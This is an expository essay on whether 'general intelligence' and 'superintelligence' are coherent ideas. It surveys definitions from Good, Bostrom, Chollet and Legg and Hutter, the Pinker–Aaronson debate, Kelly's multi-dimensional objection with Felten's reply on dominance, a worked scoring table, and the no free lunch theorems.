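# Whether an intelligence more general than any human's is a coherent idea, and what Roger Penrose argued

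## What "general intelligence" and "superintelligence" mean

General intelligence is the ability to perform or learn well across a wide range of domains. A domain is a class of tasks that draw on the same knowledge and skills, such as chess, mathematical proof or persuasion. Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that far outdoes humans in nearly all the domains people care about. People who forecast superhuman AI generally assume that one system could achieve this. Critics reply that every intelligence, whether human, animal or artificial, is specialised, so "general intelligence" describes only an ideal. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose raised a different objection, that computers lack understanding.

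The goal of general intelligence is older than the terms now used for it. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that machines would before long handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, treats this line as an early definition of general intelligence. Achieving that range proved to be the hard part. For decades AI systems succeeded in one domain at a time, and some far exceeded human level without becoming broader. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which was superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else. Such an intelligence is domain-bound, meaning its competence depends on a fit to particular domains and does not carry over to others.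 When competence does carry over, researchers call this transfer.

There is no agreed answer to how wide "a wide range" of tasks has to be, and much of the dispute is about this. *AI Evaluation* (2014) describes general intelligence as the one cognitive ability that covers all cognitive tasks. Others prefer a scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose 2025 proposal is summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), objected to a framework that sorted systems only into "narrow" and "general", and proposed five levels instead. The AI researcher François Chollet also sees generality as a spectrum. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he adds that a claim of generality means little until someone specifies the scope, the set of tasks over which the system is supposed to be general.

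Psychologists used the term "general intelligence" first, and they mean something narrower by it. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the statistical factor that captures this tendency is called g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that the AI debate has made little reference to this literature, although it contains a working definition. The two meanings are easy to confuse. g describes how people differ on tests that people can take. It does not measure how much of the space of possible tasks a human mind can handle, because, as Chollet points out, intelligence tests leave out tasks that no human could do.

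### Good's and Bostrom's definitions

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic definition of a machine beyond human level in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Such a machine could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". If s(x, d) is how well x performs in domain d, then s(machine, d) must be far above s(h, d) for every domain d and every human h. The best human may be a different person in each domain, so beating one all-round genius is not enough. The machine has to beat a chess champion at chess and a great novelist at writing novels.

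Taken literally, Good's definition is too strong for anything to satisfy. Noughts and crosses is an intellectual activity, and plenty of children play it perfectly. Perfect play leads to a draw, so nothing can far surpass them. Good presumably did not care about noughts and crosses, but his argument relied on the word "all". Designing machines is also an intellectual activity, so it follows from the definition, without looking into machine design in particular, that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could then design better ones again.

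The philosopher Nick Bostrom loosened the first quantifier. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) required an intellect that far outdoes even the best human minds "in practically every field", and counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* has the wording most people now cite, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually all" permits a few exceptions, and "of interest" excludes tasks nobody cares about, so noughts and crosses is no longer a problem for the definition. But the definition also no longer guarantees that machine design is included, so Good's inference needs that as an extra premise, which most people would grant.

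The 2014 wording also doesn't specify which humans the machine has to outperform. In 1998 Bostrom had specified the best ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the question directly ("compared to which humans?") and sets a higher standard by requiring an artificial superintelligence, or ASI, to exceed large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. Bostrom's superintelligence only has to outdo individuals. He denied that companies or the scientific community are superintelligences, even though they do things no individual can. He wrote that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than a single brain; for example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Two forecasters using these different definitions could give dates for "superintelligence" that are years apart, even if they expect the same systems to be built at the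 same times.

Bostrom's earlier definition also deliberately leaves open whether the intellect runs on one computer, many computers, or living tissue, and whether it is conscious. The definition depends only on how well the intellect performs.

### What definitions of AGI disagree about

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence and usually means a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability. But *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that "AGI" and "human-level AI" should not be used as synonyms, because humans are not general intelligences. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort the competing definitions by whether they concern systems that can do tasks or systems that can learn to do them, and by the range of tasks.

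A system can be very good at a task and still be very poor at learning new ones. Chollet's example is a lookup table that responds to each new situation by finding the most similar stored one and repeating what worked there. Given unlimited examples, the table could master any video game, but it would still have almost no ability to handle a situation unlike those it had stored. High skill in a person is decent evidence of an ability to learn, because even a chess champion had to learn the game. A machine's skill may have come from its engineers, or from more practice than any human could get through. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. A machine that outperformed every accountant on the day of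 its release, but learned a new trade more slowly than an apprentice, would rate poorly under this definition even though it would rate highly under one based on performance.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the most ambitious proposal for how wide the range of tasks should be. They condensed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The measure in their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) averages an agent's performance over all computable environments, roughly every world that a computer program could simulate, and gives simpler ones more weight.

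A more modest range covers what humans can do, but it must be narrowed before anyone can test it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a machine to match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, each worth a tenth of the total score. It excludes motor skill and touch, as well as the combined expertise of all educated people, because the target is a single adult.

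The economic definitions centre on specialist know-how, which that test omits. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* cites press reports from December 2024 that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set the threshold at systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Profit depends on prices and competitors as well as ability, so a system could meet or miss that threshold without any change in what it can do.

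In *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue that none of these ranges is neutral, because every choice of tasks involves a judgement about which tasks matter. They use physical work as an example. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine enters an average American home and makes a cup of coffee, which it cannot do without a body. But "Levels of AGI", a widely used framework that Morris and colleagues published in 2023, leaves out physical tasks.

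The same framework shows that the two axes are not perfectly separate. Its "general" category, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, covers a wide range of non-physical tasks and counts learning new skills as one of them. The top level, artificial superintelligence, is for systems that outperform every human across that range.

These differences affect whether a system counts as AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used five families of definition to assess the strong claim that current generative AI is AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim met definitions based on task performance, but not those based on levels of capability, psychological test batteries or learning efficiency. It could not be judged under the economic definitions without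 evidence that machines were replacing labour. One author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results deserve little weight for the systems of late 2026. The finding that the definitions disagree is more reliable, because they measure different quantities and newer systems will not change that.

### What it means to call a concept an idealisation

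An idealisation is a concept that describes a limiting case nothing real fully meets. A familiar example from school physics is the frictionless plane. A block sliding down a slope of angle θ accelerates at 9.8 × (sin θ − μ cos θ) metres per second squared, where μ measures the friction between block and surface. With μ at zero, a slope of 30 degrees gives 4.9. No real surface has zero friction, but a very slippery one, with μ at 0.01, gives 4.8, and a rougher one, with μ at 0.05, gives 4.5. The ideal case is nearly right for slippery surfaces, and the formula gives the size of the error for the rest.

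So a concept can be useful even if nothing real fits it exactly. The frictionless plane is useful because some real surfaces come close to it and a little friction changes the motion only a little. Nothing can come close to fitting a contradictory concept such as "the largest whole number", because adding 1 to any number produces a larger one. A critic who calls general intelligence an idealisation still has to show either that the concept is contradictory, like the largest number, or that real minds are too far from the ideal for us to learn anything about them from it.

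One mind can be more general than another even if neither is good at everything, just as one slope can be smoother than another even if neither is frictionless. A forecast that machines will become broader and more capable than people therefore doesn't assume that any mind could be good at everything.

AI theory has its own idealisation in Legg and Hutter's measure. The highest-scoring agent on it is a mathematical construction called AIXI, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as purely theoretical and unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. *From AGI to ASI* still uses it to say that an ASI would score significantly higher than an AGI, a claim that doesn't depend on exact scores. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition as infeasible because no system with finite resources could perform strongly across such a vast set of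 tasks. Their objection seems right as advice about research goals, since a project shouldn't aim to build something impossible, but it is much weaker against a concept used to compare systems that do exist.

### Who is sceptical, and of what

The best-known sceptics make separate claims, and a person can accept one and reject the others. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the technology writer Kevin Kelly doubt that "more intelligent than all humans" has a definite meaning. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who co-wrote the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, doubts that human intelligence is general, and so, with qualifications, does Chollet. Both allow that machines could surpass it. Penrose holds that no computation can achieve understanding, by which he means the conscious grasp of why something is true. Humans may be easier to overtake if LeCun is right that they are specialists.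 But if Penrose is right, a computer would still lack something that human minds have, even after mastering every domain on Bostrom's list.

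## Whether "more intelligent than all humans" can be defined

Pinker calls superintelligence incoherent, and Kelly calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. Such complaints can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence. They can mean that the concept contradicts itself, as "square circle" does, or that nobody could recognise an instance of it. They can also mean that it can't be measured on a single scale the way height can, or that the laws of nature or the limits of engineering prevent anything from fitting it.

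A concept can pass some of these tests and fail others. A perpetual motion machine breaks the laws of physics but not logic, and most people have a fair idea of what one would do, so it is recognisable but not realisable. Good cooks are recognisable and real, although no single scale ranks a pastry chef against a sushi chef. Showing that intelligence has no single scale is therefore not enough to show that superintelligence is impossible, or that people couldn't recognise it.

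The charge that the definition is contradictory is the easiest to dismiss. Good's definition requires the machine to score far above the best human in every domain. Anyone can write down a table of scores that fits this description, which would be impossible if it were contradictory. The remaining disputes are about the other three charges.

### Pinker and Aaronson

Pinker debated the question with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in June and July 2022. They began with whether larger versions of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, would lead to general intelligence. In the first round, published in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker called the concept of general intelligence meaningless, except for g, which he accepts as a measure of differences between people. He complained that most definitions are either circular or mystical. "Smarter than humans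 in every way" is circular because it doesn't explain what "smarter" means.

Pinker preferred to define intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. Whether a basketball strategy is intelligent, for example, can depend on whether the team wants to win or lose and whether it plays under professional or college rules. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments.

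The charge of circularity doesn't apply to Good's or Bostrom's definition, because both compare performance at particular activities, each with its own standard of success. Pinker's basketball example shows that a domain has to include a goal. But once the goal is fixed, one team can be better than another, and the same team can be better under both sets of rules. Andrew Gauthier, a reader of the exchange, pointed out that the same player can work out strategies for both. Even if there are as many intelligences as there are goals, one system could have a great many of them.

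Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence and gave an example instead. Suppose a computer simulates Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, a thousand times faster than the original. Starting from the physics of 1904, it would reach special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. In a year it would do a thousand years of thinking at Einstein's peak. Aaronson thought nearly anyone would call this computer superintelligent, which would leave only the engineering question of whether anyone can build it. His argument assumes that a computer can in principle do whatever a brain does, which Penrose denies.

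Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". He thought Einstein had been wrong about quantum physics, and pointed to Einstein's proposal of a world government as the answer to the danger of war. A faster Einstein, he argued, would just produce such opinions sooner. Ernest Davis, another computer scientist in the discussion, suggested imagining a sped-up version of a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity and atomic theory. He expected it to produce thousands of mediocre papers. Aaronson answered Pinker that the simulation would have Einstein's talent for finding promising theories as well as the extra speed.

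Pinker is right about this case by Bostrom's definition. A fast Einstein would be far better than anyone at theoretical physics but might still write worse novels than Jane Austen. Aaronson had also included fast simulations of Austen, John von Neumann and others, all able to work with thousands of copies of themselves. That population comes much closer to meeting the definition, if it counts as one system.

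Aaronson published a second round the following month, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* Pinker now compared superintelligence to Superman's superpowers. He argued that anyone can define "superpower" as a list that includes flight, X-ray vision and superhuman strength, and anyone would recognise it, but no advanced physiology called "superpower" produces all of these. Steroids make athletes faster and stronger, but larger doses won't make them fly. Machines can fly and see X-rays, but each uses its own technology, and the word "superpower" doesn't help anyone understand them. Pinker added that he meant superintelligence was not coherent "in the sense of being physically realizable", and was not quibbling over a word.

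Aaronson thought this was a big change of position. By "coherent" he meant roughly that people could recognise the thing if they saw it. Miracles and perpetual motion machines pass that test, but he thought square circles fail it. If Pinker agreed that people could recognise a superintelligence, then the two disagreed only about what nature allows. Aaronson saw little reason to think humans are near the limit. The birth canal and the body's energy supply restrict the size of the brain, and evolution never selected humans for skill at algebraic number theory.

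Pinker objected that recognisability was too loose a test, because he could say exactly how he would recognise a square circle. It would have four equal perpendicular sides, and all its points would be the same distance from the centre. Aaronson conceded that one could read "square circle" as a coherent concept that nothing can logically fit. This is a good reason to test for contradiction and recognisability separately, but as Aaronson said, it has little bearing on superintelligence, which nobody had shown to be contradictory.

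Pinker concluded that superintelligence, like Superman's powers, matches no single phenomenon in the world. Aaronson responded by imagining a 19th-century sceptic who hears about a device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic asks why anyone would bundle such different abilities together, as if one superpower could provide them all. This would have been a fair warning to engineers about how hard each ability would be to build, since the work took about a century, but it would have been wrong as an argument that the idea of a computer was incoherent.

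The computer shows that a long list of unlike abilities can turn out to have a common mechanism. But it is only one case, and Pinker gave an opposing example. People in the 1960s predicted nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which no law of physics forbids, but which would be very hard to make and of doubtful benefit. Bostrom's definition doesn't require a common mechanism anyway. A man who could fly, lift cars and see through walls would have Superman's powers even if each came from a different gadget. Pinker's analogy is a reasonable argument against expecting superintelligence to come from enlarging a single ingredient, but not against the definition.

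### Intelligence as a bundle of correlations

Pinker had also warned against thinking of intelligence as a "wonder stuff" that comes in different amounts. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander responded to a similar charge, that people who forecast an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a pure essence. He argued that ordinary concepts are bundles of useful correlations. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" is short for many claims, such as that Tyson would win at boxing and has the better grip. These are almost certainly all true, so one word can cover them. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, because one might box better while the other lifts more. Similarly, Einstein is smarter than a toddler, but nobody can say objectively whether he was smarter than Beethoven.

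On this account, people would have good reason to stop talking about strength if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength and neither helped anyone win fights. Alexander reports a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, and 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands, where 1 would be a perfect match. By this comparison, intelligence is about as legitimate a concept as strength, at least for people.

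The fact that human abilities go together doesn't show that machine abilities do. People share a brain design, and good health or schooling tends to improve many of their abilities at once, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else. As evidence that machine abilities do go together, Alexander points out that later GPT models beat earlier ones at both halves of the SAT. Aaronson noticed that language models learned arithmetic first, then word problems with several steps, and were still failing at olympiad problems, roughly the order in which people learn mathematics. Later models solved those too. This suggests that something like mathematical ability exists in machines as well as people, but it doesn't show that models that improve at mathematics will also improve at comforting the bereaved. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* objects that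 AI models consist of several distinct functions, so the concept of intelligence has to be broken up before anyone applies it to them.

Alexander thought machines could become smarter than people in enough ways for the comparison between humans and chimpanzees to seem appropriate. He didn't predict that they would beat people at everything, and he noted that humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees in every way either. This standard is looser than Good's, but Alexander thought it was precise enough to make sense of an intelligence explosion. He imagined a box of steroids with a lid so tight that only a very strong person can open it. Whoever opens it can become even stronger, and we can understand how this works without an exact scale of strength.

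### Kelly's many dimensions and the idea of dominance

Kelly (2017), in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, objected to placing minds on a single scale, as a chart in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* does when it runs from small animals to geniuses as if intelligence were like loudness in decibels. To Kelly this resembles the old picture of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top, although every species alive today has been evolving for equally long. No scientific measure ranks a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which is far beyond any person, but its mind is weak in other ways. Kelly expects artificial minds to differ from human ones in just as many ways, and thinks people will call them "smarter" when they are only different.

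He concludes that "smarter than humans" has no meaning because intelligence is not a single dimension. This follows only if comparing two things always requires one scale that measures both, which is false. Parfit (1991), in *Isaiah Berlin*, criticised the same step in a debate about values, accusing the philosopher John Gray of confusing values that have no precise common scale with values that can't be compared.

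The computer scientist Ed Felten answered Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Playing centre field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of them, and so is far better at the position. This relation is called dominance. One system dominates others over a set of domains if it does better than each of them in every domain. The definition compares systems only within each domain, so chess and persuasion don't need a common unit.

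Kelly himself makes claims of this kind. He predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better", meaning that no machine will dominate humans. He also concedes that he could be wrong and that the probability of some kind of AI singularity is greater than zero. But a meaningless statement can't be true or false or have a probability. His real disagreement with the forecasters is about whether such a machine could be built, and he doubts it because he thinks every mind has to trade some abilities for others. *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, an essay that sides with him, is more explicit. It describes a hypothetical organism that survives heat better than deep-vent bacteria, hunts better than a pack of orcas and beats every other species in that species' own environment. The essay concludes that such an organism can be defined but not built, and that the same is true of superintelligence.

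Dominance leaves many pairs unranked. Humans don't dominate squirrels if the set of domains includes remembering where acorns are buried, which is why the exceptions Bostrom allows are important. Unranked pairs also mean that machines need not overtake people at a single moment. Felten expected that, if machine intelligence stays multi-dimensional, machines would pass humans gradually, in one dimension after another.

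The more domains there are, the harder dominance may be to achieve. Suppose two systems are evenly matched and their results in different domains are independent. Each then has a 1 in 2 chance of winning any given domain, a 1 in 8 chance of winning all of three, and about a one in a million chance of winning all of twenty. If instead whichever system wins one domain wins them all, each has a 1 in 2 chance of winning every domain, however many there are. So the correlations that Alexander wrote about affect how likely it is that anything will ever dominate humans, but "dominates humans" has a definite meaning whether they are strong or weak.

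### A worked example

Suppose there are three domains, each with a test marked out of 100. The best human scores are 90, 85 and 80, possibly from three different people. The last two columns of the table combine the scores, the first with equal weights and the second with half the weight on domain 3 and a quarter on each of the others.

| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Equal weights | Half on domain 3 |
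|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best humans | 90 | 85 | 80 | 85 | 83.75 |
| System A | 95 | 90 | 82 | 89 | 87.25 |
| System B | 99 | 99 | 60 | 86 | 79.5 |

System A dominates the best humans, but System B doesn't, because it scores only 60 in domain 3. B's plain average is still 86 against the humans' 85, so someone who ranks by averages would call B more intelligent than all humans. If domain 3 gets half the weight and domains 1 and 2 share the rest equally, B's average falls to 79.5 and the humans' to 83.75. The humans overtake B when domain 3 has about 36.5% of the weight, only slightly more than the third it has in the plain average. A stays ahead of the humans whatever the weights are, because it scores higher in every domain.

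Changing the marking can have the same effect as changing the weights. If the examiners in domain 3 gave B's answers 50 instead of 60, A would still dominate and the order of the three in that domain would stay the same, but B's average would fall to 82.7 and the humans would overtake it.

Many everyday words depend on several underlying qualities, and D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, call the question of how to combine them dimensional aggregation. The economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting shows why there is no easy solution. If each domain is a voter that ranks the systems from best to worst, the task is to find a rule that turns any set of these rankings into one complete and consistent overall ranking. The rule should respect dominance and compare any two systems without regard to how a third performs. With three or more systems, the only rules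 that meet all these conditions copy one domain's ranking and ignore the rest. One option is to leave some pairs unranked, as dominance does. Another is to set how many points in chess are worth one point in persuasion, as in a weighted average, but people can reasonably disagree about the number.

Dominance only means that a machine is better, but Bostrom's definition requires it to be much better. System A's lead of two points in domain 3 probably isn't enough. Calling a lead large requires a meaningful measure within the domain, even if it doesn't carry over to other domains. Chess has such a measure, since a player rated 400 points higher should take about 91% of the available points in a match. It is much less clear how to measure a large lead in wisdom, which Bostrom's 1998 definition includes.

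### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop the case against a single scale in much more detail. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's criticism of what they call the linear model, on which AI advances from narrow systems to human level and then to superintelligence. They imagine someone who lists every type of task, weights each one, measures a system's performance and combines the results into one number. One such method might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there will always be another, about equally plausible, that gives a very different result. They also doubt that the number would stand for any one thing. Human vision and grasping an object with five fingers are both sophisticated capacities, but there is no obvious reason to group either with solving verbal puzzles.

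They call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it thinks as people do, and expect AI to be "strange". A strange intelligence combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in a pattern that no person has, sometimes even within one domain. Schneider calls a system that is far above humans in some ways and well below them in others a "savant system". A single test is therefore weak evidence of a system's general ability. A program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle makes an error that no person would make, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as evidence that they lack general intelligence. Likewise, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities that usually accompany such a score in people.

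The argument works well against claims about exactly where System B stands in relation to humans. Two models with different weights can rank B differently, and there may be no fact that settles which ranking is right. The argument doesn't work against System A, because any model that uses these three domains and scores better performance higher will rank A above the best humans.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a machine that outperforms people at virtually every intellectual task is unlikely. They expect people to stay ahead in some areas as long as humans and machines have different architectures. This is a prediction about which machines will exist, and the concept could be perfectly clear even if the prediction is right. The prediction also doesn't quite exclude superintelligence, since Bostrom's definition permits exceptions. A machine could be both strange and superintelligent if the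 remaining human strengths were few and unimportant.

### Choosing and dividing the domains

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that there is no uniquely correct way to divide tasks into types, and the choice of division does affect dominance. Suppose domain 3 is mathematics, and someone splits it into proving theorems and choosing which problems to work on. System A scored 94 for proofs and 70 for choosing problems, which averages to 82. The best humans scored 80 at each. A now loses at choosing problems, so it no longer dominates, although performance hasn't changed. Merging domains can instead create dominance. If all three original domains become one, scored by their plain average, System B beats the best humans in the only domain and so dominates them.

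A critic who wants to deny that a machine dominates humans can keep dividing domains until some person wins in one of them, and an enthusiast can keep merging domains until the machine wins in all of them. Fixing the list of domains before anyone sees the results helps prevent this. Using narrow domains also helps, because when the score in a broad domain is an average of the scores in its parts, a machine that leads in every part must also lead in the whole, but a machine can lead in the whole while trailing in some part.

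A reader of Felten's post objected that people know the component skills of playing centre field better than those of intelligence. That is a fair objection, and it means that any claim of dominance is relative to a list of domains. "Better than the best humans in these forty domains" is still a definite claim, and a critic who thinks the list omits something important can name it.

A list of domains that people care about will favour people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that humans can't detect electric fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation, and that nearly all human plans would fail in the deep sea or interstellar space. They consider it anthropocentric to define general intelligence by the tasks and environments humans happen to prefer. This seems right as a criticism of the term "general intelligence". But someone who wants to know whether machines will outdo humans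 at science or politics has good reason to choose those domains. That choice also makes the test harder for the machine, because people value these tasks and have practised them.

The list of tasks used to define superintelligence should probably exclude some activities. Pinker asked whether surpassing humans at "everything" would include human goals such as becoming notorious or vindicating a pet idea. Aaronson mentioned competitions that admit only humans, and decisions that matter to people because they made them themselves. Counting such tasks would make superintelligence impossible by definition, however capable machines became.

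### Which humans, and how many machines

"All humans" can mean each person taken separately or humanity working together. The top row of the table gives the best score in each domain, but the people who achieved those scores worked separately. If people working together could score 92, 91 and 93, then System A, with 95, 90 and 82, would beat them only in domain 1. In a passage of *Superintelligence* that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, Bostrom describes a machine that first matches the human baseline, later matches the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and finally becomes a "strong superintelligence" that vastly exceeds that combined capability.

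Nobody has a good general estimate of how far apart the first two levels are. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, reports little research on how much more intelligent human systems become as more people join. It notes that companies, governments and academic fields tend to move slowly compared with the people in them. The gap presumably depends on the domain, since a thousand chemists can test far more compounds than one can, but a thousand people can't tell a joke better than a good comedian.

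The same question applies to machines. Kelly observes that machines as a class can beat any individual human at physical feats, from lifting weights to precision cutting, but no one machine beats an average person at everything that person does. The class does better because different machines can do different tasks. Suppose three specialist programs each score 99 in their own domain and 10 in the other two. No single program dominates humans. But if a simple program passes each task to the right specialist, the combined system scores 99 in every domain and easily dominates humans.

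Bostrom's complaint that companies do worse than a single brain in many fields doesn't apply to the package. His other requirement, that a superintelligence be an intellect, is harder to judge because he doesn't explain what makes something one. One practical approach is to test for it with tasks that need several kinds of expertise at once. Designing a drug trial that regulators will approve takes medicine, statistics and persuasion, and three specialists that can't share what they know would do it badly. If a team of agents did such tasks better than the best humans, it could reasonably count as one system, whatever its internal structure.

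For some purposes it doesn't matter whether the team counts as one entity. *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, from Eric Drexler's newsletter, argues that even AI at a superintelligent level can be a pool of resources that people apply to their tasks, with no single agent competent at everything. Aaronson supposed, for the sake of argument, that every AI stayed narrow but that for any goal there was one that outperformed the world's best humans. People would still be in an unprecedented situation, he argued. One program might write the best romantic comedies and another the best books on cognitive science, and people would no longer be the best at any important task. Kelly could accept all of this and still hold that no single entity does everything better than we do.

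## Whether any mind or machine could be good at everything

Every comparison so far has used a limited list of domains, and Bostrom's definition covers only those that people care about. A mind that was "general" in the literal sense would be good at every problem that could exist, and several mathematical results show that there is no such mind. But these results all rely on problems nobody is likely to face, so they have much less bearing on whether machines could surpass people at the things people do.

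### The no free lunch theorem

According to the best-known result, the no free lunch theorem, all learning or search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). A learner is given some labelled examples and is scored only on how well it labels examples it hasn't seen, because it could get the others right by memorising them. Wolpert showed that for any two learners there are, loosely speaking, "as many" problems where the first makes fewer errors as problems where the second does.

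A small case shows why. Suppose there are three species of mushroom, each either edible (1) or poisonous (0), which allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. A learner finds out that the first species is edible, which leaves four combinations, and has to guess whether the second and third are edible. The table shows the number of correct guesses made by three learners in each combination. The optimist guesses that both species are edible, the pessimist guesses that both are poisonous, and the hedger guesses that the second is edible and the third poisonous.

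| True labels of species 2 and 3 | Optimist (1, 1) | Pessimist (0, 0) | Hedger (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every learner gets one of the two right on average, the same as flipping coins. The second species is edible in two of the four rows and poisonous in the other two, so either guess about it is right half the time. The same is true of the third species, so the average number of correct guesses is one. The argument works for any number of species. If n labels are unseen, 2ⁿ combinations remain, each guess is right in half of them, and every learner averages n/2 correct guesses. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) works through a similar case with eight kinds of porridge, six of which the learner has already tasted.

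The version for search covers methods that look for the best option by trying one after another. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered every way of assigning values to a finite set of options. On average over all of these, any two methods do equally well after the same number of tries, as long as neither tries the same option twice. Under these conditions, a method that moves toward higher values is on average no better at finding the highest one than a method that moves toward lower values.

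The theorem also applies to a machine that has many methods and picks one for each problem, because picking among methods is itself a method. This contradicts the argument in *Human ≠ AGI* that such a machine could escape the theorem by picking the right method each time. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives the example of cross-validation, a standard procedure that tests several learners on held-back data and uses the one that did best. Averaged over every possible problem, using the one that did worst works equally well. So a package of specialist programs can beat random guessing only if something about the problems lets it pick the right specialist.

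### What happens when some problems are likelier than others

The tie depends on giving all four combinations the same weight, as the averages in the table do. Suppose instead that related mushrooms tend to be alike. Once the first turns out to be edible, there is a 70% chance that both of the others are edible and a 10% chance of each of the other three combinations. The optimist can now expect 1.6 correct guesses out of 2, and the pessimist only 0.4.

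Giving every combination equal weight amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything. However many species a learner has tasted, the next one is still as likely to be poisonous as edible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that this is a serious problem for the claim that all learning methods are equivalent, and that Wolpert never justified the assumption.

Wolpert says he uses equal weights to study how a method's success depends on its fit to the problems it meets, and isn't advocating them. He adds that unequal weights don't favour any particular method until someone specifies them. If related mushrooms tended to be opposites, for example, the pessimist would have done better. Wolpert and Macready had already shown that the methods tie again when their results are averaged over every possible set of weights. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only repeats the assumption one level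 up, because nobody has justified treating all sets of weights equally either.

This is partly a dispute about whether anyone can justify learning from experience without relying on experience, which philosophers have argued about since David Hume in the 18th century. It doesn't have to be settled before comparing humans with machines, because someone who seriously doubted that the world has regularities would have no reason to trust human learning either.

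*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) also gives direct evidence that real problems are unlike a random draw from all possible ones. It measures regularity by how far data can be compressed. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them in a loop. Random data almost never compress. The chance that a random string of bits can be shortened by at least 21 bits is at most about one in a million.

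Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels in real datasets. For most datasets, the compressed labels were much smaller than random labels would have been. The researchers also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into images and trained computer-vision networks on them. The tables had none of the spatial structure of a photograph, but the networks still learned to predict cases they hadn't seen. Language models also assigned higher probabilities to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, even before training.

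This is good evidence that one kind of learner can do much better than chance in domains that seem to have little in common. It doesn't show that the learner would be the best in each domain, and a specialist might still beat it at predicting airline delays.

The search theorem has a similar weakness. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all methods tie over a finite set of equally likely problems only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that for each problem it contains, it also contains every version with the same values shuffled among the options. Maps of real hills don't meet this condition, because neighbouring points on a hill have similar heights, and shuffling the heights would produce a field of random spikes. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to meet it either.

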